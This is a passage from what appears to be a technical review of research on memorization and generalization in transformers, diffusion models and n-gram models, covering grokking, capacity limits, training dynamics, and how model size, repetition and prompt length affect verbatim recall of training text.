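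The formulas also predict that with more data, the number of bits to memorize grows a little faster than p², while the number of passes needed to generalize falls slightly. Beyond a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), the two curves should no longer meet, and generalization should be faster at every model size. Song and Ye had fitted the formulas to primes up to 139, so they tested this prediction by training models on larger primes. Consistent grokking still appeared in five cases past the predicted limit, at 173, 181 and 191, but no model size showed it at 193, 197 or 199.

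A model with enough capacity can therefore memorize, but whether it memorizes first depends partly on how fast it memorizes and how fast it generalizes. The evidence comes from small transformers on one family of tasks, and the gap between predicted and observed onset changed with the training settings. A model learning to divide may also memorize some answers along the way, so the measured time to generalize may not reflect generalization alone.

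### Do larger models rely more on memory?

In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) conclude that small models learn rules because they lack the capacity to memorize, while larger models have that capacity and memorize instead. They trained four transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, answered the missing problems correctly in all 40 attempts. Models with about 5,300, 20,000 and 10.6 million parameters got none of them right, although they answered everything else correctly. When trained to recall 50 capital cities, the smallest model got 8% right and the other three got 100%. No model solved the missing problems after training on both tasks together.

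The pattern held when Barron and White gave all the models the same weight decay and dropout, and the largest model still failed after 1.5 million training steps. But the test consists of only four problems, and the smallest model hadn't learned to add. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it scored 0% on addition and 4.75% on subtraction. Barron and White call its success narrow extrapolation. They also reported each model's best score from checks made every 250 steps, and those checks included the missing problems, which favours a model whose accuracy fluctuates.

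The size of the dataset matters more for the general claim that large models generalize worse than small ones. If all 28 possible answers were equally likely, the 196 training answers would take less than 1,000 bits to store, so the largest model had thousands of times the capacity it needed to memorize them. Song and Ye's formulas predict that a large model should memorize first on such a small dataset, but that enough data removes this advantage at every model size. Developers train released models on far more text than the models can store. Barron and White cite an experiment by Maltoni and Ferrara in which nanoGPT, the code they also started from, learned 7-bit binary addition and multiplication without simply memorizing examples. Scaling laws for language models, such as those of Kaplan and colleagues (2020), predict lower loss on unseen text as models and their training data grow together.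 *Too Big to Think* is therefore good evidence that excess capacity can let a model avoid learning a rule when it has very little data, but poor evidence for the general claim.

### The order of events during training

Two studies from September 2026 follow memorization and generalization through training. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) trains models on an artificial language simple enough to calculate how well a model could do from the grammar alone. The language has 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one token from each of the categories A to E, in that order, and one from category U at the beginning or end. A model that gives every token equal probability needs 35.4 bits to encode a sentence, and a model that has learned only the grammar, perfectly, needs 20.9. A code length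 below 20.9 bits means that the model has learned something about which sentences it trained on.

The team trained three transformers on half of the 100,000 possible ABCDE combinations and tested them on combinations they had not seen. Early in training, the code lengths of seen and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits in all three models. The smallest model stayed there. In the middle one, the code length of seen sentences later dropped below 20.9 bits while that of unseen sentences slowly rose. The same happened more strongly in the largest model, which by the end gave nearly every seen sentence a shorter code than the unseen ones.

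The differences between the models fit what the capacity experiments would predict. Recording which half of the 100,000 combinations were in the training data takes about 100,000 bits. By a rough count from their dimensions, the models had about 2,000, 30,000 and 210,000 parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest could hold about 7% of that record, the middle one roughly all of it and the largest seven times as much. Memorizing the record could save at most one bit per training sentence, but it made the largest model's predictions for unseen sentences much worse.

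A second experiment shows the same change inside the models. In another artificial language, tokens of category M always come before tokens of category N. Wang and colleagues invented tokens by choosing points between the models' internal representations of real ones. By step 300, their largest model treated an invented token close to the M tokens as an M and predicted an N next. After very long training on the same 8,000 sequences, it no longer predicted an N even after a token from the exact centre of the M category. It still usually predicted correctly after real M tokens, so the rule it had learned for the whole category now worked only for the category's real members.

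Wang and colleagues present these results as evidence against the account of Morris and colleagues, in which a model memorizes until it is full and only then generalizes. But Morris and colleagues compared models trained on different amounts of data, whereas Wang and colleagues followed individual models over time on fixed data. The artificial-language results show that a model need not memorize first during training, but they don't contradict the finding that capacity limits how much a trained model has stored. The order is also the reverse of grokking, probably in part because these models trained without weight decay. Varma and colleagues, whom Song and Ye cite, argue that weight decay eventually favours the general solution because that solution works with smaller parameters.

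Results for natural language are more mixed. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, whose developers published the training data and many checkpoints saved during training. For each model, they sampled 32 memorized sequences that occurred up to five times in the data and 32 that occurred more often. They compared these with equally common sequences that the finished model had not memorized.

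In the one-billion-parameter model, the loss on often-repeated sequences had diverged from the comparison group's by step 256. The loss on rarer ones had diverged by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction for the next token was correct more than 80% of the time on memorized sequences, nearly double the rate on the others. The model developed basic grammar over the same period, reaching its first plateau at about step 10,000 on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one.

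This finding covers only 128 sequences per model, half of them chosen because the finished model had memorized them. It shows when the models learned those sequences but gives little evidence of how much of early training is memorization overall. BLiMP also covers only basic grammar. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce the recorded memorization for 10 to 20% of the sequences they sampled, which they attributed to small numerical differences.

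They also found that updates from other text and from weight decay kept undoing what the model had learned about the often-repeated sequences, so it had to see them again to keep them. The rarer memorized sequences met little such interference, which may be why the model could memorize them from a few occurrences. The interference was weaker in larger models. Setting a very small set of parameters to zero removed almost all the recitation but barely changed the loss on the comparison sequences, so the stored passages were at least partly separable from the model's general ability.

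### Image diffusion models

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, show the same competition. During training, a network receives images with random noise added and learns to remove the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Each step relies on the score, the direction of change that makes the noisy image more probable.

A diffusion model that fitted its training objective perfectly could only copy its training images, unless the training set were astronomically large. Its best estimate of the clean image would be an average of the training images, weighted by how well each one matches the noisy version. As the noise decreases, the closest training image gets almost all the weight, so the model outputs that image. Similarly, a counting model can only repeat its training text when the context occurs there just once. Diffusion models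 produce new images because training doesn't reach a perfect fit.

In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measured how much data a model needs before it stops copying. They trained models of four sizes on between 10 and 100,000 ImageNet photos. They counted a generated image as memorized if its distance to the nearest training image was at most a third of its distance to the second nearest. For each combination of model size and training-set size, they also trained four models, each on its own random training set, and estimated how much a generated image reveals about which set its model was trained on. They fitted a formula to these estimates to find, for each model size, the critical training-set size around which this dependence drops away.

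| Parameters | Network width | Critical training-set size (images) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 million | 64 | 350 |
| 20 million | 96 | 511 |
| 44 million | 128 | 673 |
| 83 million | 160 | 836 |

For models of every size, nearly all generated images were copies when the training set was very small. About half were copies when the training set was a quarter of the critical size, and none were when it was just above that size. Image quality improved as the models had more images to copy, worsened just after copying stopped, when the models produced new but blurry pictures, and then improved again with more data. This resembles the double descent in text.

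The formula also worked outside the range of the data it was fitted to. Pai and colleagues fitted it to only the three smaller models, then predicted the results for the largest on 250,000 images. The estimated dependence on the training set came within 7% of the prediction and the quality score within 15%. As predicted, none of the generated images were copies.

The critical size grows much more slowly than capacity, rising only 2.4 times when the number of parameters rises twelvefold. If these networks could also store the 3.6 bits per parameter measured in language models, the largest could hold about 3,000 uncompressed training images, but it stopped copying before the training set reached 1,000. Something other than capacity must have limited it, most likely training time.

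In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small greyscale photos of faces for millions of steps. A model with 4 million parameters made good images after about 100,000 steps, however many photos it was trained on. It began copying later, after about 300 steps per training photo, which is around 300,000 steps with 1,024 photos and would be nearly 10 million with 32,768. With more data, the model therefore spends longer making good images without copying, and a developer who stops training during that period avoids memorization even if the model has ample capacity for it.

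The delay also appeared when every training step used the whole dataset, so it can't be only because models with more training photos see each one less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the function the network has to learn. The smooth part of the score is close to the score for faces in general, and networks learn smooth functions first. The sharp features that lead back to individual photos take longer to learn, and longer still when there are more photos. When the training set is too large for the network to represent these features, the model never copies photos, however long it trains.

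Doubling the network's width halved both the training time before it made good images and the training time before it started copying. The number of photos at which the two times coincide, about 330 by these figures, stayed roughly the same from 1 million to 16 million parameters. In Song and Ye's arithmetic experiments, by contrast, size sped up memorization more than generalization, so a larger model is sometimes but not always more inclined to memorize before it generalizes.

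The two times may also explain why the critical size depends on the width. If copying begins after a number of steps proportional to the number of images divided by the width, then a model trained for a fixed number of steps can copy a number of images proportional to its width. Pai and colleagues trained every model near the critical sizes for 10,000 steps, and the critical size was between 5.2 and 5.5 images per unit of width in all four cases. This supports the explanation only tentatively, because the two teams used different training methods and Pai and colleagues also made their wider networks deeper. If the explanation is right, longer training would raise the critical sizes in the table.

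Diffusion models fall short of a perfect fit partly because of their design. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) studies networks built from convolutions, which process an image through small windows. Such a network cleans up each part of the image using only the area around it, and it treats a given patch the same way wherever it appears. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers had long seen these two properties only as limitations that kept the models from making perfect copies.

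Kamb and Ganguli worked out what the best possible network with these two properties would do. Each region of the image moves towards training patches that match its surroundings, and neighbouring regions can draw on different training images, so the result is a mosaic of training patches that fit together locally. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially. The formulas contain no trained network. After calibrating a single setting that changes during generation, Kamb and Ganguli used them to predict the output of trained convolutional models image by image, with a median r² (the share of variation explained) between 0.94 and 0.96 on four datasets.

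The size of the window corresponds to the order of a counting model. A small patch resembles patches in many training images, just as a two-word context occurs in many places in a text, so the model has several ways to continue. A patch the size of the whole image would match only one training image, and the model would copy it. The predictions were less accurate (a median r² of about 0.77) for networks that also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another.

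Small windows also cause errors like those of low-order text. Kamb and Ganguli point out that diffusion models are notorious for drawing the wrong number of fingers, and Kamb (2026), in *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, attributes such inconsistencies to excessive locality. A patch that shows one finger next to another is plausible whether the hand has four fingers or six, just as each short run of words in a low-order sentence is plausible even if the whole sentence makes no sense.

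## Which n-gram predictions hold for transformers

A convolutional image model copies less because each part of its output depends on only a small patch of the input. A transformer can use its whole context window, which can hold tens of thousands of tokens. That is far more than the 10 to 22 tokens at which a counting model trained on a modern corpus would start to repeat its training text. Transformers repeat some passages, but most of what they write is new.

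Window length alone can't explain the difference, because counting models and transformers also behave differently when their windows are equal. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, compared them on 529 million tokens of TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. In this text, 60% of eight-token runs occur only once. One of the counting models looks up the longest recent context that also occurs in the training text and mixes the result with overall word frequencies. Its predictions for unseen stories improved up to three tokens of context, then got worse because long exact matches were rare. The transformers kept improving with longer contexts up to 31 tokens, the longest compared.

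### Rules made from training counts

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, asked how much of a transformer's behaviour simple counts can describe. The test used a transformer with 160 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, and a set of n-gram rules. Each rule keeps, drops or replaces with a wildcard each of the last few tokens, up to seven. It then finds every place in the training data that matches the resulting pattern and gives a token t the probability

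R(t) = count(pattern followed by t) / count(pattern followed by any token)

After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up those three words and another looks up "the dog". A third looks up "the * dog", which also matches "the brown dog" and "the furry dog". With seven tokens of context, there are 378 different rules.

For each token in 100 unseen stories, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the transformer's, then checked whether the two had the same top prediction. They agreed on 79% of tokens, and on 68% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia.

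| Rules to choose from | Number of rules | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The longest recent context found in the training data | 1 | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| The most recent tokens, from none to seven | 8 | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, but free to drop any token | 128 | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, but free to use wildcards too | 378 | 78.9% | 67.7% |

The higher figures overstate how well the rules predict the transformer, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction. The single rule in the top row, which involves no such choice, matches the transformer much less often. A large enough set of rules could match any top prediction, since a set with one rule for each vocabulary word would always include the right one. Nguyen therefore measured the distance between the rules' and the transformer's full probability distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for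 no overlap. On TinyStories the average distance fell from 0.47 with the single rule to 0.27 with all 378, so the larger set describes the model better. Nguyen still calls the rules a description and not an explanation, because they don't predict which rule will fit.

The result that bears most directly on copying concerns contexts that occur once in the training data, after which a plain counting model can only copy. Nguyen compared the transformer's predictions for about 6,000 seven-token contexts with the exact counts. The more often a context occurred, the closer the two were. For contexts that occurred once, some predictions nearly matched the recorded continuation and others had almost nothing in common with it. (The model saw these seven tokens without the text before them, unlike in most of its training, which may have weakened its recall.)

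Nguyen also trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. Where the copies agreed, a rule using some or all of the recent tokens usually fit their predictions, even when the full context was rare. This resembles how smoothed n-gram models fall back on shorter contexts.

### From short contexts to long ones

Early in training, the predictions of Nguyen's model moved closer to those of n-gram rules of every length. They then moved away from the predictions of rules that use four tokens or fewer, while still approaching those of rules that use six or seven.

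A larger model, trained for ten passes through the stories, overfitted, and its loss on unseen stories began to rise. When Nguyen tested it on its own training data with only the last two to seven tokens as context, that loss rose too. Nguyen interprets this as the model using its capacity to memorize full contexts and losing what it had learned about shorter ones. A developer could therefore detect overfitting without held-out data by watching the loss on short pieces of training text. But the evidence comes from one model on one dataset, and an average loss could easily miss a few memorized passages.

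*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) later extended the finding about training to 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some were transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, two designs without standard attention. The test sentences did not occur in any model's training data. During training, the predictions of every kind of model correlated most strongly first with word frequency, then with two-word statistics, and so on up to five words. Larger models moved further away from the short n-grams.

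Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict each model's output from a word's frequency, its five-word statistics and its similarity in meaning to the context. After the earliest training steps, these measures always explained at least half of the variation. They explained least for the largest models late in training, which had probably learned patterns that five-word counts don't capture. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) gives a similar explanation for why the best modern transformers can be worse than more n-gram-like models at predicting how long people spend reading each word.

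There is also a theoretical reason to expect transformers to learn to use short contexts before longer ones. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) shows that, for attention-only transformers learning n-gram statistics, solutions that use too short a context are near-stationary points. The training loss is almost flat there, so a model can stay near such a solution for a while before it learns to use more tokens.

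### Transformers trained on known n-gram models

Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in natural text, so Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, built random n-gram models whose probabilities they knew. They drew 50,000 strings of about 40 symbols from each model, then trained transformers and smoothed counting models on the strings. Earlier theoretical work had proved that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, so the experiment tested whether transformers actually learn them.

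In some of the random models, every context had its own arbitrary next-symbol probabilities, so one context gave no information about another. In others, each symbol had a list of random numbers, and a single formula turned the lists for a context into probabilities, so contexts made of similar symbols had similar continuations. The table shows how far each trained model was from the original, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

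| Probabilities in the original model | Symbols of context | Alphabet size | Best counting method | Transformer | Simple neural n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 5 | 8 | 3.0 | 67.1 | 60.9 |
| Arbitrary | 5 | 16 | 50.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| Shared formula | 5 | 16 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Shared formula | 7 | 64 | 25.7 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Shared formula | 11 | 256 | 89.9 | 34.0 | 11.2 |

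With an alphabet of eight symbols and a context of five, there are 32,768 possible contexts and about 2 million training symbols, so each context appears about 60 times on average. That is enough for a counting model to estimate arbitrary probabilities well, but the transformer does far worse. This fits the experiments on random data, in which models needed many passes to store arbitrary associations.

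With an alphabet of 64 and seven symbols of context, there are more than 4 trillion contexts, and the training strings cover almost none of them. The transformer did much better than counting here because what it learns from one context also applies to others. When there were few enough contexts to count, counting did slightly better than the transformer, even with a shared formula. The simple neural model, which sees a fixed number of symbols and has no attention, did best wherever there was a shared formula. The advantage over counting therefore comes from sharing parameters between contexts and doesn't require attention.

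### Counting inside the prompt

A transformer can also collect statistics from its prompt. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on prompts of 10 to 20 strings, with each prompt drawn from a different small artificial language. The test languages were new, so a model could do well only by learning from the strings in its prompt.

In one eight-layer transformer, attention heads in the second and third layers each attend to the previous token, which lets each position carry information about the two tokens before it. A head in the fifth layer then attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the latest two tokens. If the prompt contains A B C and later A B, the head attends to C.

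Akyürek and colleagues also measured how far a 12-layer transformer's predictions were from the true language and from the predictions of simpler methods, on the same scale from 0 to 1. The transformer was 0.36 away from the true language and 0.21 away from a model that counts three-token runs in the prompt. It was closest, at 0.16, to a small network that learns how to weight counts of one-, two- and three-token runs. The researchers suggest that the transformer has an implicit smoothing mechanism of this kind, but similar output doesn't prove that it computes its predictions the same way.

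These heads search a 1,000-token window for earlier occurrences of a short context, so a longer window tends to give them more matches. A counting model of order 1,000 instead treats all 1,000 tokens as a single context, which matches at most one training passage.

Researchers have since built counting directly into models. Akyürek and colleagues added ready-made n-gram heads to models with 340 million parameters, which lowered perplexity on natural text by up to 6.7%. *The COUNT* (2026) describes a method that looks up the most frequent continuations of recent tokens in a fixed table and adds them to the transformer's input.

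### Similar contexts instead of identical ones

These results suggest why a transformer with a long window doesn't always copy its training data. A counting model treats "the tired dog" and "the sleepy dog" as unrelated, so if each occurs once, followed by a different word, the model reproduces each continuation exactly. A transformer represents the two phrases by similar numbers, so training on one also changes its prediction after the other, and a continuation that appeared once in training gets only part of the probability. Kneser-Ney smoothing shares information only between a context and its shortened versions, whereas a transformer learns which contexts to treat as alike.

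There is good evidence that sharing between contexts improves prediction. Svete and colleagues showed this by varying only whether the contexts had anything in common. Das and colleagues showed it on natural language with a tree-gram, a model that merges neighbouring tokens step by step and uses the same parameters for every context. The tree-gram predicted about as well as the transformers for runs of up to about eight tokens, whereas exact matching stopped improving at four. Deep transformers did better at longer contexts. Nguyen's results also support the benefit of sharing, since adding wildcards raised agreement with the transformer by eight or nine percentage points.

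The claim that this sharing keeps large models from copying is still a conjecture, because these experiments measured prediction, not copying. Models that predict new text equally well can copy at very different rates, as the Kneser-Ney calculation showed. Limited capacity could instead be what prevents copying, since a released model is too small to store most of its training text.

Morris and colleagues trained models on very small datasets, which left the models with spare capacity, and these models completed every training sequence. Sharing between similar contexts is therefore not enough to prevent copying. A transformer can learn to tell such contexts apart when it has enough capacity and sees them often enough. Its smoothing is not a fixed discount like Kneser-Ney's, and capacity probably determines how strong the smoothing is.

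### A warning signal in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning creates these conditions because it trains a finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned eight open models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples at a time. After each pass through the data, they prompted the model with 12 to 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 20 exactly. They also measured partial overlap, the share of four-, five- and six-token runs that the output had in common with the true continuation, in any order.

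Examples that a model would reproduce exactly after the next training pass usually already had a higher overlap than examples it never reproduced. The gap was wider in larger models. It was widest for summarization and instruction following, and small for classification and question answering. Much of the memorization happened before the model reached its best loss on unseen examples, so stopping training then would be too late to prevent it.

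Slack and Al Moubayed then stopped training once the average overlap reached 20%. This cut the share of reproduced examples from 12.2% to 5.5% in a model with 2.8 billion parameters and from 25.7% to 11.6% in one with 70 billion. The models' scores on the intended tasks were seven to eight points below their best. Adding a penalty for excessive confidence in short runs worked better, reducing the average share of reproduced examples to 5.45% while lowering scores by about five points.

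Overlap with the training data doesn't show whether a model memorized a text or the text was simply predictable. A model can match many stock phrases in a news summary without having stored the summary, and such summaries are also among the easiest texts to complete exactly. The change from matching short runs to matching whole passages resembles the shift from short to long n-grams in ordinary training, but nobody has shown that the same process causes both.

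### The predictions, one by one

The table compares what counting and smoothing predict with what researchers have found in transformers.

| Prediction | Result for transformers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Most contexts become unique after a small number of tokens. | Holds | This is a property of the text. In TinyStories, 60% of eight-token runs occur once (Das and colleagues). |
| Predictions after frequent contexts approach the counts. | Holds | The more often a context occurred, the closer the transformer came to its exact counts (Nguyen). |
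| Loss on unseen text gives little warning of copying. | Holds in fine-tuning | Models memorized many examples before that loss reached its best value (Slack and Al Moubayed). |
| Models fall back on shorter contexts when long ones are rare. | Holds in changed form | The rules that fit best also skip tokens inside the context or replace them with wildcards (Nguyen). |
| A higher order brings more copying. | Holds in changed form | The window doesn't set the order. Models shift towards longer n-grams as they train (Michaelov and colleagues), and an overfitted model memorizes full contexts (Nguyen). |
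| A longer prompt makes copying more likely. | Holds in changed form | It usually does, but the effect depends on what the extra tokens are and where the prompt starts (Carlini and colleagues; Xu and colleagues). |
| A context seen once determines the next token. | Fails | Predictions after such contexts ranged from near-copies to something entirely different (Nguyen). |
| Longer contexts stop improving predictions after a few tokens. | Fails | Transformers kept improving up to 31 tokens (Das and colleagues). |
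| Enough examples of each context are enough to learn arbitrary probabilities. | Fails | Transformers did far worse than counting on the same strings (Svete and colleagues). |
| A very long window turns nearly all output into copying. | Fails | Apertus models with windows of about 64,000 tokens recited none of the planted excerpts, although their training method also discourages recitation. |

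## How model size, repetition and prompt length affect recall of training text

A transformer usually becomes more likely to recite a training passage when it has more parameters, when its training data contain more copies of the passage, or when the prompt includes more of it. Carlini and colleagues measured all three effects in 2022 using GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training data, the Pile, was a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, so they could take test passages straight from it.

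### Three log-linear relationships

The team collected about 500,000 passages of 50 to 500 tokens, deliberately including many that the Pile repeats often. They gave a model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage and counted a success only if greedy decoding produced those 50 tokens exactly. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, number of repetitions and prompt length, so each successive doubling of a given factor added about the same number of percentage points.

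- Ten times as many parameters added 19 percentage points, or about six points for each doubling.
- Models rarely recited passages with only a few copies in the training data, but the rate climbed steadily up to about 900 copies.
- The 6-billion-parameter model recited 33% of the passages from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts.

The line for model size fits almost perfectly, but it passes through only four points, one for each GPT-Neo model.

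Larger models also predict unseen text better, which could by itself produce more exact matches. To check this, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases, and its rate didn't grow with model size.

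The 19-point slope applies only to a sample full of repeated text. When the team drew passages at random and used 950-token prompts, the largest model recited 7% and the smallest 4%. That is a difference of three points over a 48-fold range of sizes, compared with the 32 points the original slope would give. The team estimated from the random sample that the largest model can recite at least 1% of the Pile that GPT-2 cannot. This is about 65 million passages of 50 tokens, which would take up 6.5 billion bits at 100 bits each. That is less than a third of what the model could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter.

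Other model families reproduced much less. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated collection that overlaps with the Pile. Their recall also grew with size, but an OPT model with 66 billion parameters memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. T5 models, which learn to fill in deleted words, recalled 3.5% of the passages with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. T5 also recalled passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. The passages with 138 to 158 copies consisted mostly of whitespace, which is easy to predict.

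Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested all 146 million segments in the deduplicated Pile on Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The number of fully recited segments rose more between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters than between 2.8 and 12 billion, and they concluded that memorization has a maximum. This is weak evidence, because the first range covers a 40-fold increase in size and the second only about fourfold, so a log-linear relationship would also give a smaller rise over the second.

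The number of recited segments rose almost exponentially as prompts got longer. Chen and colleagues also looked up how common each token is in the training data. In recited segments, token frequency jumps where the prompt ends and the continuation begins. In segments the model failed to recite, frequency drops there, and in half-recited ones it drops about halfway through the continuation. They suggest that common opening words make a passage easier to remember. But a continuation that opens with common words is also easier to predict, whether or not the model has stored it.

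Studies of finished models can't separate such causes. Text repeated hundreds of times in a corpus includes a lot of licences and boilerplate, which differ from other text in more than their number of copies. A larger model has more room to store passages, but it also learns more about language in general from the same data. A longer prompt helps identify a passage, but it also gives the model more to predict from. The comparison with GPT-2 removes the easiest passages, but researchers have to change the training data to find out what causes recall.

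### Adding passages during training

In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training a saved Pythia model in two separate runs, one on the original data and one with new passages swapped in at regular intervals. The 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, came from web pages published after the Pile, so the model could not have seen them before. They then measured the longest stretch that greedy decoding reproduced exactly from a prompt of 8 to 64 tokens.

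Models saved later in training memorized longer stretches of text after the same number of exposures. Model size doesn't change during training, so something else must also improve recall. Huang, Yang and Potts suggest that a better model needs fewer bits to encode ordinary text, so it has less to store.

Practice is another possible reason. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (Speicher, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that models memorize new random strings faster after memorizing others. A Pythia model with a billion parameters needed 29 passes to memorize its first string of 1,024 letters, but only 8 after it had memorized 15 others. The Stanford results partly support this explanation, because later models also memorized longer stretches of passages whose tokens the team had shuffled, and knowing English helps little with shuffled text.

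Xu and colleagues controlled repetition from the start of training. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens, of which 2% came from books and the rest from educational web pages. They randomly assigned book excerpts to groups of 500 and repeated each group a set number of times, from 1 to 128, so the heavily repeated excerpts were not inherently more predictable than the others. The table shows the longest continuation each model recited perfectly when given the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, and how many excerpts it recited to that length.

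| Copies in training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2 excerpts) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

No model reproduced even 50 tokens of an excerpt that had fewer than eight copies in the training data. The largest model reproduced more excerpts in full at 32 copies than the smaller models did at 128, so size can partly make up for less repetition. From 32 copies upward, the largest model reproduced roughly a hundred more excerpts in full each time the number of copies doubled, which is close to the log-linear pattern.

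### Passages seen only once

The evidence conflicts on whether a model can memorize a passage it has seen once. Huang, Yang and Potts inserted passages a single time and followed the models for 200 training steps. At best, a model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced about 12 tokens, and it did worse when each training step covered more text. Their tests used 128 examples per step, while Pythia's original training used 1,024. They also examined rare passages that the finished model could recite, and found that these were templates, variants of more common text or predictable patterns.

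Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied models with 1 and 7 billion parameters in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* and reached a different conclusion. They looked for passages that occurred once early in training and that the compression program zlib could shorten by less than 20%. They gave the models 32 tokens from a passage and counted the edits needed to turn the output into the true next 64 tokens. Most passages were never memorized, but those that were tended to stay memorized. Models sometimes failed to recite a passage but did so thousands of steps later, apparently without seeing it again.

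The team could also recover these passages by making small random changes to the model's parameters 200 times per passage and keeping the closest output. Sampling 200 outputs from the unaltered model did not recover them. Changing the parameters also failed for passages that the model had never memorized or had not yet seen, so the recovered passages must have left some trace in the parameters.

The weak point is how Duan and colleagues counted exposures. They treated two texts as repeats only if they shared an unbroken run of at least 30 tokens, so differently worded versions of a passage counted as separate texts. In one of their examples, an automated Spanish message from an Ubuntu chat channel, the model's output drifted towards wording that is not in the recorded passage but reads like another version of the same message. Another example is a stock disclaimer like those on many blogs.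 The zlib test doesn't exclude such text, because it compresses each passage on its own without checking for similar passages elsewhere.

The Stanford result is also incomplete because 200 steps are too few to detect recall that returns thousands of steps later. The evidence suggests that a model rarely stores a typical passage from one exposure, and that many apparent exceptions resemble other passages in the training data. The parameter experiment shows that a model's failure to recite a passage at one point in training is poor evidence that it has forgotten the passage. To test single exposures properly, researchers would have to insert a truly new passage once and test the model's recall of it until the end of training.

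### Where the prompt begins

Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduce more memorized text when given longer prompts, but Xu and colleagues found that longer prompts lowered recall in smaller models if the prompt came from the very start of an excerpt. When Xu's team started the prompt 64 or 128 tokens into the excerpt, recall dropped sharply in every model. Longer prompts then improved recall, but never enough to make up for the drop, and the 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the 3-billion-parameter one.

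Xu and colleagues attribute this to the earliest tokens, which receive a disproportionate share of a transformer's attention and could cue recall of the rest. To test whether the cue was the special token that marks the start of a document, they retrained the smallest model with that token hidden. Recall from the start of an excerpt barely changed, so the opening words were enough to cue it.

The most likely explanation for the conflict is the position of the copies in the training window. Each book excerpt in the Xu experiment filled the model's whole 8,192-token window, so its opening words were in the same position every time. In the Pile, copies of a passage can occur at different depths in different documents, so a model can't rely on a fixed position. A prompt from such a passage resembles one that starts partway into a book excerpt, where Xu and colleagues also found that longer prompts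 improve recall. They list Carlini and colleagues among the studies that prompt from the beginning of documents, but Carlini and colleagues used the beginning of each sampled passage, which need not be the beginning of a document.

Carlini and colleagues required an exact match over 50 tokens, while Xu and colleagues measured overlap over the next 500. In the Xu tests, a longer prompt moved those 500 tokens deeper into the excerpt, so part of the decline may come from the change in the text the model had to recite. Training on copies that start at different points in the excerpt would show how much of the decline comes from position.

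### How a prompt identifies a passage

A prompt may trigger recall mainly by identifying the passage, so that the model can retrieve what comes next. In a counting model, the most recent tokens identify the passage once there are enough of them to form a unique sequence. A transformer can use distinctive tokens anywhere in the prompt, and a few may be enough.

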